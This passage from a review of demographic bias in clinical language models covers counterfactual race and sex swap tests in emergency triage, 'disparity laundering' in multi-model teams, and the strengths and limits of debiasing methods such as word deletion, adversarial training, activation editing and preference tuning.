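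Stigmatizing language had much more influence than the patient's stated race, sex or age, but the comparison is uneven because some versions contained as many as 21 stigmatizing phrases. Some phrases also changed the facts. In one neutral version, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed," while in its counterpart the patient "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early." A model could reasonably respond to the difference between "sometimes" and "frequently," so part of the measured effect may not be bias.

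## Tests that change only the patient's stated identity

A counterfactual test changes the patient's stated race, sex or other identity, keeps the rest of the text the same, and checks whether the model's output changes. Both versions describe the same illness, so a difference in output can't come from one group being sicker, as a performance gap can. The test also works on models whose inner workings are secret, because researchers only need to send in text and read the output. It has become the usual way to look for demographic bias in large language models.

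### One patient with fever, described two ways

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) includes a complete example from emergency triage, where staff decide how soon each patient needs care. The example is based on a real record in MIMIC-IV. A 47-year-old man arrives with a fever two days after a medical procedure. He has no cough, pain or other symptoms, but he once had a sudden cardiac arrest. The model rates his urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

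The test has four steps:

1. Write one version that begins "A 47-year-old White male" and another that begins "A 47-year-old Black male." Keep every other character the same.
2. Give the model each version separately, so that it never sees both.
3. Repeat each version several times.
4. Compare the ratings.

The model Qwen3 gave five independent answers for each version. It rated the White patient a 3 every time, but rated the Black patient a 2 in three answers and a 3 in the other two.

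This difference could easily be chance. If race had no effect, the three ratings of 2 would all fall in the same version about one time in six. Language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so a borderline patient may get different ratings from the same text. In another of the paper's cases, a team of Qwen3 models rated the White version 4, 3 and 4 in three runs and the Black version 3 each time. A researcher who had done only the second run would have found no difference.

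Suppose a model gives a patient a rating of 2 in 40% of runs and 3 in the other 60%, whatever the patient's stated race. If each version of the case, differing only in stated race, is run once, the two ratings will differ 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. With 100 runs of each version, the share of 2s will usually differ by less than 14 percentage points, so a larger gap would suggest that stated race affects this patient's rating. Testing whether the effect is general requires more patients, because further runs of the same case only measure the effect in that case more precisely.

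Studies with many cases usually report how often the two versions of a case get different answers:

flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs

Random variation raises the flip rate even if identity has no effect. It should push answers in both directions equally, however, so the difference between the directions is a better guide to bias:

net shift = (pairs that favor group A − pairs that favor group B) / all pairs

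The net shift can also miss bias, because a model that treated women as more urgent than men for one complaint and less urgent for another could have a net shift of zero.

### When a changed answer is medically right

A different answer is an error only if the stated identity should not matter. Nothing about the man's fever suggests that race should affect how soon a doctor sees him. But a 25-year-old woman with sudden pain in the lower abdomen could have an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding. A model would be right to rate her case as more urgent than that of a man of the same age with the same pain.

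Researchers differ in how they handle cases where a patient's identity may be clinically relevant. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, assume that neither sex nor race should change a triage rating. They acknowledge that sex may sometimes justify a different decision, but note that the current Emergency Severity Index guidelines contain no rules based on demographics. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, left out obstetric cases and did not swap the sex of patients with complaints such as testicular or ovarian problems. They kept other abdominal pain cases, although sex can still be relevant to them.

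In some tasks, the patient's identity can't affect the right answer. If a sentence says that a patient has no job, the patient is unemployed whatever their race. A classifier that labels two versions of the sentence differently when only the stated race has changed must be wrong about at least one.

Changing only the stated identity also leaves any proxies for it in the text unchanged. If a model already infers a patient's race from the rest of a note, adding the word "Black" may change the output little, and the test would miss the effect of that inference.

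### Fine-tuned models and ChatGPT

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, compared smaller fine-tuned models with ChatGPT at finding statements about a patient's employment, housing, transportation, children, relationships and social support. They fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, a general model from Google, on notes about cancer patients in Boston.

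The researchers couldn't send real notes to ChatGPT, so they tested both systems on sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-4 then added a race and a sex to each sentence, changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower," for example. People checked the results, which left 419 sentences for one task and 253 for the other.

| Task | Labels changed by fine-tuned Flan-T5 | Labels changed by ChatGPT | P value |
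|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a social circumstance | 14.3% | 21.5% | 0.007 |
| Mention of an adverse circumstance, such as unemployment | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.005 |

The fine-tuned models were more stable, though they still changed their labels for about one sentence in seven on the first task. ChatGPT changed its labels more often when the added description was female than when it was male (P = 0.01 on the first task). Black and Hispanic descriptions caused the most changes, but no difference between demographic groups other than the one between female and male descriptions was statistically significant for either system.

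Most of the label changes may have little to do with demographics. Guevara and colleagues compared each sentence with a version that had extra words, and any extra words might change a label. GPT-4 also sometimes altered the grammar. The example in its instructions changes "Owner operator food truck" to "Asian woman owner operator of a food truck." Adding a neutral description such as "tall" instead would have shown how many labels change for reasons unrelated to race or sex.

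The result doesn't extend to BERT models either. Guevara and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy but ran the identity test only on their best models, which had 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, about 27 and 100 times as many as BERT. The result does suggest that training on labeled examples can make a model less sensitive to identity than instructions alone, perhaps because the model learns from the examples which words matter for the task.

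### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Early tests of GPT-4 were often small. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023) had the model diagnose and triage 45 cases, then repeated the test with "White" or "Black" added. If this changed 5% of the answers, only about two of the 45 would differ. Lee, Shang and colleagues describe a triage study of this size in which demographic information did not affect accuracy, but they doubt that the finding generalizes.

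The best-known early study, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), found biases in several clinical uses of the model. In one part of the study, GPT-4 wrote patient cases for given diseases. According to Lee, Shang and colleagues, 97% of the patients it described with sarcoidosis, which causes clumps of inflamed tissue in the lungs and other organs, were Black.

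Docking and colleagues repeated the case-writing part with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and found larger racial differences than with GPT-4. Across 18 conditions, the share of Black patients in the cases exceeded published US figures by a median of 15 percentage points for GPT-4, 31 for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 for o3-mini. At least one racial group's share differed from the published figure by more than 20 points in 12 conditions for GPT-4, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 for o3-mini.

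Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make the problem worse. They read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases and found that the model chose patients based on which groups a disease is "more prevalent" in, without using any figures. But the GPT-4 results came from the earlier study, which used somewhat different prompts, so the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is not a controlled test of reasoning.

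Writing a case is also a different task from assessing one. A model that nearly always describes sarcoidosis patients as Black might still diagnose a white patient correctly from the symptoms. Finding out requires a test that keeps the symptoms fixed and changes only the patient's stated identity.

### Changing a patient's sex in emergency triage

Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from emergency records in MIMIC-IV, changing the patient's sex and first name within each pair. Five models rated the urgency of every case, with the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness.

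All five models had flip rates well above 5%, the level that Young and Matthews chose in advance as the limit of random variation. They conclude that all five are systematically sensitive to gender, but their own data suggest that random variation was much larger than 5% for some of them.

Young and Matthews also removed the name, age and sex from both texts in each pair. They treat this as a way to reduce bias, but it also measures noise, because the two texts should then be practically identical. The table shows the flip rates with and without the patient's identity. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the net shift toward rating women as less urgent than men.

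| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Flip rate, identity removed from both | Less urgent for women, per case less urgent for men | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15* | 4.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34* | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92* | −1.8% |

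\* The 95% confidence interval excludes 1, which would mean no preference.

Removing the identity eliminated almost all of Gemini's flips, so most of them were probably caused by the changed name or sex. The remaining 0.5% is close to the 0.4% that Young and Matthews found when they gave Gemini the same 500 cases twice. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, nearly identical texts produced about as many flips as texts describing different patients, or more. Removing age may add noise by making some cases harder to rate, particularly for Nemotron. Even so, the flip rates of these three models are not good evidence of sensitivity to gender.

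The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, and this imbalance disappeared when the identity was removed. Young and Matthews also changed the name and the sex separately. Replacing a first name with another from the same sex and race changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, almost as many as changing only the sex (11.0%). But the name changes moved ratings up and down about equally, while changing the sex led DeepSeek to rate women as less urgent 1.57 times as often as men.

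Chest pain produced the most lopsided results. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. The ratio for Gemini was 4.8 to 1. Real differences in heart disease rates between men and women could justify part of this gap, but a model that rates women with chest pain as less urgent would also repeat doctors' under-diagnosis of women. For abdominal pain, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.4 times as often as the man, although a possible ectopic pregnancy would justify greater urgency for some women.

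Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's ratings with whether the hospital admitted each patient. Among patients with the same rating, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. If the model had greatly underestimated women's needs, women should have been admitted more often than men with the same rating. But this check isn't sensitive enough to exclude the effect in the table. Admission rates at neighboring rating levels differ by 11 to 23 points, so a net shift of 4.4% would change them by only about 1 point. Admissions also depend on doctors, who may be biased themselves.

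An earlier study of emergency visits in Bordeaux, France, found that identical patients got less urgent ratings about 2.1% more often when the text described them as women. Young and Matthews call their own results substantially larger, but they compare a ratio of flips with a percentage. The net shifts in the table range from −1.8% to 4.4%, similar in size to the French result.

Lee, Shang and colleagues tested sex and race together. They assigned 12 identities to each of about 190 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Differences by sex were larger in some racial groups, a pattern that a test of sex alone would average out. They also fine-tuned BioBERT on 10,000 emergency visits. It got 67.9% of ratings correct, against 67.8% for the best method based on a large model, but they didn't include it in the identity test. A hospital could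 therefore reasonably choose this small model for its accuracy without knowing whether it has the same bias.

### Race in triage by single models and teams

Wang, Wang and Yang used 120 emergency cases to test how a patient's stated race affects the ratings of five models, each with downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. The table covers ratings the models made independently. The last column shows the net shift toward greater urgency for the Black version, calculated from the paper's counts.

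| Model | Flip rate | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

All five models favored the Black version by a wider margin than random variation alone would produce. But the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because each case contributed 12 pairs of ratings, so Qwen3's 80 flips toward the Black version could have come from as few as seven patients.

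The Hispanic and Asian versions also tended to get more urgent ratings than the White version, but by smaller amounts. Since all three comparisons use the same White version, the models may be responding to the word "White" as much as to the other labels. Comparing each version with one that names no race could distinguish these possibilities.

The largest test of this kind had a similar result. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues collected 1.7 million answers from nine models about 1,000 emergency cases. According to Wang, Wang and Yang, the models steered marginalized patients toward more urgent or more invasive care. But the direction of racial bias is not the same for every model and task. Lee, Shang and colleagues cite another study in which models recommended better treatment for white patients than for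 Black patients with identical clinical information.

Wang, Wang and Yang count more urgent care as a harm, although it might seem harmless or even a useful correction, since human staff have given Black patients less urgent ratings in matched cases. They reason that an emergency department has limited staff, so moving one patient forward delays others. Unneeded tests and hospital stays also carry risks.

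On the 60 cases where the researchers compared the models' ratings with the hospital record, each model's average error was almost the same for both versions. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so rating a Black patient as more urgent often moved the answer slightly closer to the recorded one. A hospital that checked only for equal accuracy would miss the difference and conclude that the models were fair.

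Wang, Wang and Yang mainly studied what happens when several copies of a model discuss a patient before deciding. Developers build such teams hoping the members will correct one another's mistakes. The five members of each team gave independent ratings, read some or all of the others' ratings over two rounds, and passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. The researchers tested four patterns of communication, from every member reading all the others' ratings to a chain in which each member read only one other's.

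In the fever case, two of the five members first rated the Black patient 3, the same as the White patient, but changed their ratings to 2 after reading the others' answers. The team's final ratings were unanimous, with 2 for the Black patient and 3 for the White patient. Either decision looks reasonable alone, and no member saw both versions, so the discussion could not expose the difference. Wang, Wang and Yang call this disparity laundering.

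The Black version received the more urgent average rating in all 20 combinations of model and communication pattern. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, and the largest gap was equivalent to moving about 7 patients in 100 by one level. The Black version's average rating was more urgent in 57 of 60 separate runs, and the gap was exactly zero in the other three.

The experiment shows that discussion doesn't reliably remove the gap, but it doesn't establish the claim that some communication patterns amplify the bias. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 of a level both before and after discussion. The increases and decreases in particular teams could be noise, because the initial gaps varied just as much. Mistral's initial gap was 0.022 in one set of runs and 0.086 in another, and the communication pattern could not have caused that difference because the members had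 not yet communicated.

The models' explanations did not help identify decisions that differed by race. The researchers asked Qwen3 and Mistral to give a reason for every rating. In 62 of 720 pairs, the team's decision differed between the Black and White versions, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

In the same paper, changing the patient's sex in 118 cases produced no disparity in the final decisions of teams of Qwen3 models. In one communication pattern, however, recommendations for scans moved toward male patients during discussion in all ten cases where the gap changed. The researchers describe this finding as exploratory, and it comes from one of many comparisons they could have made.

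### Whether medical training helps

Further training on medical text doesn't guarantee that a large model will give equal ratings. In Wang, Wang and Yang's test of five models, Google's medical model MedGemma had a net shift of 4.8% by race, which placed it third, between the general models Llama and Qwen3. A fair test of whether medical training reduces bias would compare MedGemma with the general model it came from, which was not one of the five.

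In a larger study, Yang, Gu and colleagues tested 107 models on 35 clinical tasks with real patient data and used a program to search the models' reasoning for stigmatizing terms. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports an average rate of 1.80% for medical models and 2.00% for general ones, a difference that was not significant. The rate was 2.35% for reasoning models and 1.70% for other models.

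The models' output contained some stigmatizing language in about 84% of the combinations of model and task, but most of that language may have come from the original notes. The output contained more of it than the notes did in only about 20% of the combinations. Because this study didn't vary the patients' stated identity, it can't show whether models write more harshly about particular groups.

Models that used more stigmatizing language also tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.30). Yesil Science presents the lower accuracy as a result of the bias. The correlation could equally arise because weaker models are worse at both the task and choosing words, or because difficult tasks involve patients whom doctors describe in harsher terms.

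### Outcomes and null results

A changed rating is easier to judge if researchers know what happened to the patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in which Jarrett and colleagues used emergency records from Stanford and the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three models with downloadable weights which patient to treat first. Given neutral clinical information, each model picked the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time.

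The researchers then added a detail to the sicker patient's record. If the model switched to the other patient, the detail had lowered the sicker patient's priority. The test doesn't require deciding in advance whether the detail should matter, because a detail that improved predictions would lead to better choices.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shifts, but a history of frequent emergency visits changed the tools' choice for the worse in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

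Stigmatizing descriptions reduced performance by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more than neutral ones. But the two descriptions didn't always state the same facts. In one example, the neutral version was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatizing version was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today," which describes a patient with different medical risks.

The null result for race doesn't contradict Wang, Wang and Yang's finding. They asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and the effect was a few hundredths of a level. A shift that small may not change which of two patients is chosen unless they are almost tied. A count of harmful switches would also miss the effect if adding "Black" to a record makes the patient seem slightly more urgent, because that will rarely lower the priority of a Black patient who later deteriorates.

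*DiversityMedQA*, which changed patients' gender and ethnicity in medical exam questions, found few significant differences in accuracy. This is reassuring for questions with one right answer, which the clinical facts usually settle. It is weaker evidence about triage or pain relief, where several answers may be defensible and a model can favor one group without making more errors.

Null results may be underrepresented in the literature because researchers and journals may be less likely to publish them. Omar and colleagues warn of this publication bias in their 2025 systematic review, which found that 22 of 24 studies of medical language models reported bias. Young and Matthews give the review's figures as 93.7% of studies for gender and 90.9% for race, which would fit 15 of 16 studies that examined gender and 10 of 11 that examined race. The review's count also doesn't measure the size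 of the bias. A study counts the same whether it finds a significant shift in one of several models or large shifts in all of them.

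## Attempts to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce demographic bias by editing clinical notes, changing how a model trains, altering its internal activity and rewriting its instructions. Most of these methods make a patient's sex or race harder for the model to use. Researchers usually check whether the model can still detect the patient's group, or whether it gives the same answer to two versions of a case. Fewer studies check whether errors decrease for patients the model had served badly.

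### Removing gendered words from notes

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, deleted the words that best distinguish women's notes from men's. They ranked all words by frequency in each set of notes and scored each word by comparing its two ranks, r₁ and r₂. Apart from a constant,

score = |1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α + 1)), with α = 1/3

The formula gives more weight to common words. A word that ranks 10th in women's notes and 1,000th in men's notes scores about three times as high as one that ranks 1,000th in women's notes and 100,000th in men's. The researchers then deleted words from the top of the list until they had removed a chosen share of the total score. In MIMIC-III, 268 words made up the first 10%. They included "she" and "husband," but also medical words such as "hypothyroidism," which ranked 12th.

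To test the edited notes, Minot and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models to predict the patient's sex and, separately, each of the ten most common diagnoses. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. For sex, the coefficient fell from above 0.9 to about 0.2 after the first 10% cut. The scores for most diagnoses fell much less, and the score for atrial fibrillation in men stayed at 0.48 after the same cut. With 70% of the total removed, most of the diagnosis classifiers lost between 5% and 40% of their original score. The classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power, though it had scored only about 0.2 to begin with.

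A second experiment shows that such a test can easily overstate success. The researchers removed 20 handpicked words, such as pronouns, from about 1,300 notes and varied how long they trained the models to predict sex.

| Model | All words, one pass through the notes | 20 words removed, one pass | 20 words removed, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

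Deleting words such as "she" did not stop BERT from predicting the patient's sex. After ten passes through the training notes, it had recovered almost all of its accuracy using the remaining words. The deletion had seemed to hide sex completely after one pass, but one pass allowed fewer than 30 updates to the model, because each update used 48 notes. That was enough to learn what "she" indicates but not to learn weaker clues. Deleting race words also fails because the rest of the note still contains proxies for race.

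### Training against a second network

Adversarial debiasing leaves the notes alone and tries to stop the model from representing the patient's group. Zhang and colleagues added it to the pretraining of their clinical BERT. BERT places a marker at the start of each input, and the marker's embedding serves as a summary of the text. The method works as follows:

1. BERT reads a pair of passages from the notes and produces the summary embedding.
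2. A small network, called the adversary, predicts the patient's sex from that embedding. There is one adversary for each passage.
3. Training adjusts the adversaries so that their predictions improve.
4. Training adjusts BERT in the opposite direction, so that their predictions get worse, while BERT continues to learn its usual tasks.

BERT therefore learns to minimize

error on hidden words + error on sentence pairs − λ × error in predicting sex

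where λ sets how much weight hiding the patient's sex receives. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1. They then repeated their 57 prediction tasks with the new embeddings. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women, meaning a difference in the share of sick patients found, fell from 13 to 9. The number with a significant specificity gap stayed at 20.

They also trained separate models to hide language, race and insurance. The table shows the number of tasks with significant gaps before and after debiasing, without correction for multiple tests. (The column headings in the paper's tables for race and insurance appear to be swapped, so these figures come from the columns that match its main results.)

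| Patients | Recall gaps before | Recall gaps after | Parity gaps before | Parity gaps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| English speakers | 7 | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| White | 4 | 6 | 22 | 20 |
| Black | 5 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 6 | 18 | 17 |
| Asian | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Race recorded as "other" | 10 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Medicare | 33 | 34 | 51 | 49 |
| Medicaid | 20 | 16 | 31 | 32 |
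| Private insurance | 15 | 14 | 41 | 41 |

Across all rows, recall gaps fell from 122 to 117 and parity gaps stayed at 238. The drop in recall gaps by sex could easily be due to chance, since Amir and colleagues also found fewer of them than expected when they retrained similar classifiers without debiasing.

The patient's sex also remained in the embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new network to predict it, the AUC was 0.867, compared with 0.917 without adversarial training. BERT had learned to produce embeddings that defeated the two three-layer adversaries it trained with, but a new network could use information they had missed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversaries were too weak for a model of BERT's size, but training one as large as BERT would have been impractical.

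The design probably made the patient's sex even harder to hide. The adversaries appear to have received only the summary embedding from BERT's last layer, while the disease classifiers used its last four layers. Pretraining also trained BERT to predict hidden words such as "he" and "she," which requires information about the patient's sex. BERT could therefore predict these words and still prevent the adversaries from detecting the patient's sex by keeping that information outside the summary embedding.

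Even removing every trace of sex from the embeddings would not have guaranteed equal recall. A classifier using only those embeddings would flag men and women equally often. This is demographic parity, which conflicts with equal recall when one sex has more of a disease. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using an adversary during fine-tuning instead, when the correct diagnoses are available. The adversary could then try to predict sex separately among sick and healthy patients, and training the classifier to make those predictions fail would push it toward equal recall and specificity.

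### Changing activity inside the model

Researchers can also edit a model after training. One method, projection, starts by finding a direction in the embeddings that separates two groups, such as text about Black patients and text about white patients. It then subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along that direction:

new embedding = h − (h · v)v

where h is the original embedding and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024), in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, report that debiasing reduced both kinds of bias without harming performance on other tasks. Ahsan and Wallace cite the study as evidence for projection in masked language models, but only in controlled settings.

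Projection assumes that a model stores group membership in a simple form, which seems closer to the truth for sex than for race. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied OLMo, a general model with 7 billion parameters. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in US studies. They then gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male," copied its activity at the word "Male" in one middle layer, and inserted that activity at the name of the disease while the model wrote new cases. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied activity, all 1,000 new patients were men.

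No single layer controlled race so completely. Changing several neighboring layers at once worked better, which suggests that OLMo spreads information about race across more layers.

Inserting activity that represents a sex or race into a model is more useful for measuring bias than for removing it, because a model that treats every patient as a man is no less biased. Ahsan and colleagues used this technique to assign a sex or race to 1,000 patients with anxiety without adding any words to their notes. OLMo predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the inserted activity represented a woman instead of a man, and 8.25 points more often when it represented a Black patient instead of a white one. Stating the sex or race in words gave differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively.

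Ahsan and Wallace tried to reduce bias by switching off the feature for Black patients that they had found in two Gemma 2 models. They had the models write 500 cases for each of three conditions and compared the results with those from adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of cases that described a Black patient.

| Condition | No change | Added instruction | Feature switched off |
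|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature reduced the exaggeration more than the instruction did for all three conditions. But the comparison treats a lower share as better and sets no target, so it doesn't show whether the final shares were right.

The method did little when the models had to judge real hospital summaries or cases of patients in pain. When the larger model was asked whether a patient was at risk of fibroids, its odds of answering "yes" were about 1.7 times as high if the summary described the patient as Black instead of white. Switching off nine features related to race reduced this ratio only to about 1.6. In three of the five model-task combinations, it had no effect on the racial difference.

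Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's representation of race may overlap with its representations of clinical concepts in these harder tasks. If the same internal activity represents both a patient's race and a disease, switching it off would also remove information about the disease.

### Instructions and tuning

A simple instruction worked better on those tasks. When Ahsan and Wallace added "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race," the racial difference shrank significantly in four of the five combinations. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. A hospital would therefore need to test such an instruction on each task.

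Instructions can also specify who the patient is. Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, fine-tuned seven models on 2,048 French clinical cases, 51% of them about men. The models then wrote 21,000 cases covering ten conditions. When the prompt didn't mention sex, 64.4% of the cases described men and 33.5% described women. For heart attacks, there were 8.1 men for every woman, although men account for about 60% of real cases.

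Naming the patient's sex in the prompt mostly corrected the imbalance. The models wrote about a woman in 87.9% of cases when asked for one, and about a man in 87.5% when asked for one. A developer who needs synthetic cases can therefore choose the mix of patients. But the models still gave the wrong sex in 23.8% of breast cancer cases, mostly by writing about women when asked for men. A dataset built this way would include fewer male breast cancer patients than the developer requested, so a classifier trained on it would have fewer examples of them to learn from.

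Ducel and colleagues point out that the right mix of male and female patients is uncertain. An equal split would be wrong for prostate cancer, while the recorded split for heart attacks may reflect doctors' failure to diagnose them in women. Naming the patient's sex also doesn't ensure that the rest of the case is free of stereotypes.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, instead trained models to answer as though the patient's identity had not been stated. They began with about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention demographics. Google's Gemini, which served as the teacher, answered each question. The researchers then added a randomly chosen sex, race or ethnicity to the question and had the model they wanted to improve answer it twice. A separate program measured which answer was closer in meaning to Gemini's, and that one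 became the preferred answer. Finally, they tuned the model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones:

loss = −log σ(β × (average log probability of preferred answer − average log probability of rejected answer) − γ)

The averages are per token, so a long answer has no built-in disadvantage. σ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the preference, and γ sets how large the margin between the two answers should be.

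The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pain relief, referrals, scans and triage. Before tuning, the medical model OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups in 6 of 10 cases, and by 35 points in one. Tuning reduced the average of the largest differences between groups in all four models. It also removed the statistically significant differences in pain treatment from Meditron, another medical model. Accuracy on 500 questions about research abstracts did not fall much.

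These are the most encouraging results of any method here, but they measure consistency more than quality of care. A model that refused pain relief to everyone would show no difference between groups. The preferred answer also may not be fairer than the rejected one, because both may be biased or both unbiased. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the tests show the method still works. Using each model as its own teacher reduced bias slightly less than using Gemini.

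*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to general models. Developers often tune a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers according to what people prefer. If those preferences are prejudiced, the tuned model can learn the prejudice. The method therefore adds fairness constraints to the reward model's training. It reduced biased answers from three models on a general benchmark of social stereotypes, but its effect on clinical decisions was not tested.

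### When hiding a patient's group could harm them

The main objection to these methods is that sex and race are sometimes medically useful. When Minot and colleagues removed gendered words, the classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power. Women account for 61% of the MIMIC-III patients with these infections, so they would bear most of the harm if a hospital used that classifier. The first set of words they removed also included "hypothyroidism," a diagnosis that matters whatever the patient's sex. Their ten main tests could not directly measure the effect of removing it, because hypothyroidism was not one of the ten conditions.

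The evidence that debiasing usually preserves overall accuracy is limited. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.996 between their models' scores on the 57 tasks before and after debiasing, but the correlation would be just as high if every score had dropped by the same amount, and it can be high despite a large loss on one task. For conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical signaling, a measure of how well the classifier finds sick patients without false alarms fell from 38.8% to 26.9%. Some other tasks improved, so this loss may be partly due to chance. Overall accuracy also can't show whether results got worse for one group while improving for another.

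A smaller gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean that a model works better for the disadvantaged group. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of sick men and 70% of sick women. The gap closes if the classifier starts finding 80% of the women, or if it starts finding only 70% of the men. Counting the tasks with significant gaps doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether using a fairer model would be ethical if it worsened outcomes for one group, and would leave such decisions to health care providers, case by case. The providers' patients can judge the trade-off only if developers report recall for each group before and after the change.

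A better approach is to hide a patient's demographic group only where it should not affect the answer. Ahsan and Wallace reject removing race completely for this reason, and test tasks such as pain relief, where patients with equal symptoms should receive equal treatment. Poulain and colleagues likewise recommend checking that the answer to a question should not differ between groups before using it for training. For example, they would exclude questions about pregnancy complications for men.

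This approach answers much of the objection when a model has one known use. It is harder to apply to a pretrained model that hospitals will use for many tasks, because its developers would have to decide once, for all of those tasks, whether it should represent sex. A patient's sex can help identify a urinary tract infection but can be irrelevant to whether a patient in pain needs relief. Changing the classifier is therefore easier to justify than erasing sex from the pretrained model.

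### Tests on Bio-ClinicalBERT and BioGPT

Few of these experiments used the small models that hospitals and researchers have most often adopted. Zhang and colleagues debiased their own model, built from SciBERT. Minot and colleagues cite Alsentzer and colleagues for their Clinical BERT, but Alsentzer's group released versions built on both BERT and BioBERT, and it is unclear which one Minot's group used. The experiments on internal features used OLMo and Gemma 2. The French study included BioMistral, and the preference tuning included Meditron and OpenBioLLM. These three models are all much larger than Bio-ClinicalBERT or BioGPT.

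Developers could delete words from the training text of BioGPT or Bio-ClinicalBERT, and could also apply projection to either model's embeddings. Instructions to ignore race are a poor fit because neither model was trained to follow instructions. Preference tuning would suit BioGPT better, because the method requires a model that generates answers.

In their depression study, Sogancioglu and Kaya tried to reduce bias in a classifier that used Bio-ClinicalBERT's embeddings by removing pronouns from the training notes. This reversed the gap in missed cases between men and women instead of closing it, probably because the classifier then relied more on what Bio-ClinicalBERT had learned in pretraining.

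## How model bias can reach a patient

A biased prediction affects a patient only if it changes what someone does. A clinical language model usually influences treatment through a classifier, an alert and a doctor, and much of the evidence about bias covers only the classifier and the alert. The bias can start with unequal care in the past, because classifiers often learn from records of what doctors decided.

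### Unequal treatment in the records

Emergency doctors in the United States have long treated pain unequally by race and sex. *Trends in Opioid Prescribing by Race/Ethnicity for Patients Seeking Care in US Emergency Departments* (Pletcher, Kertesz and colleagues, 2008) covered visits for pain from 1993 to 2005. White patients received an opioid in 31% of visits, compared with 28% for Asian and other patients, 24% for Hispanic patients and 23% for Black patients. *Gender Disparity in Analgesic Treatment of Emergency Department Patients with Acute Abdominal Pain* (Chen, Shofer and colleagues, 2008) covered patients with sudden abdominal pain. Women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of the women received pain relief, compared with 67% of the men.

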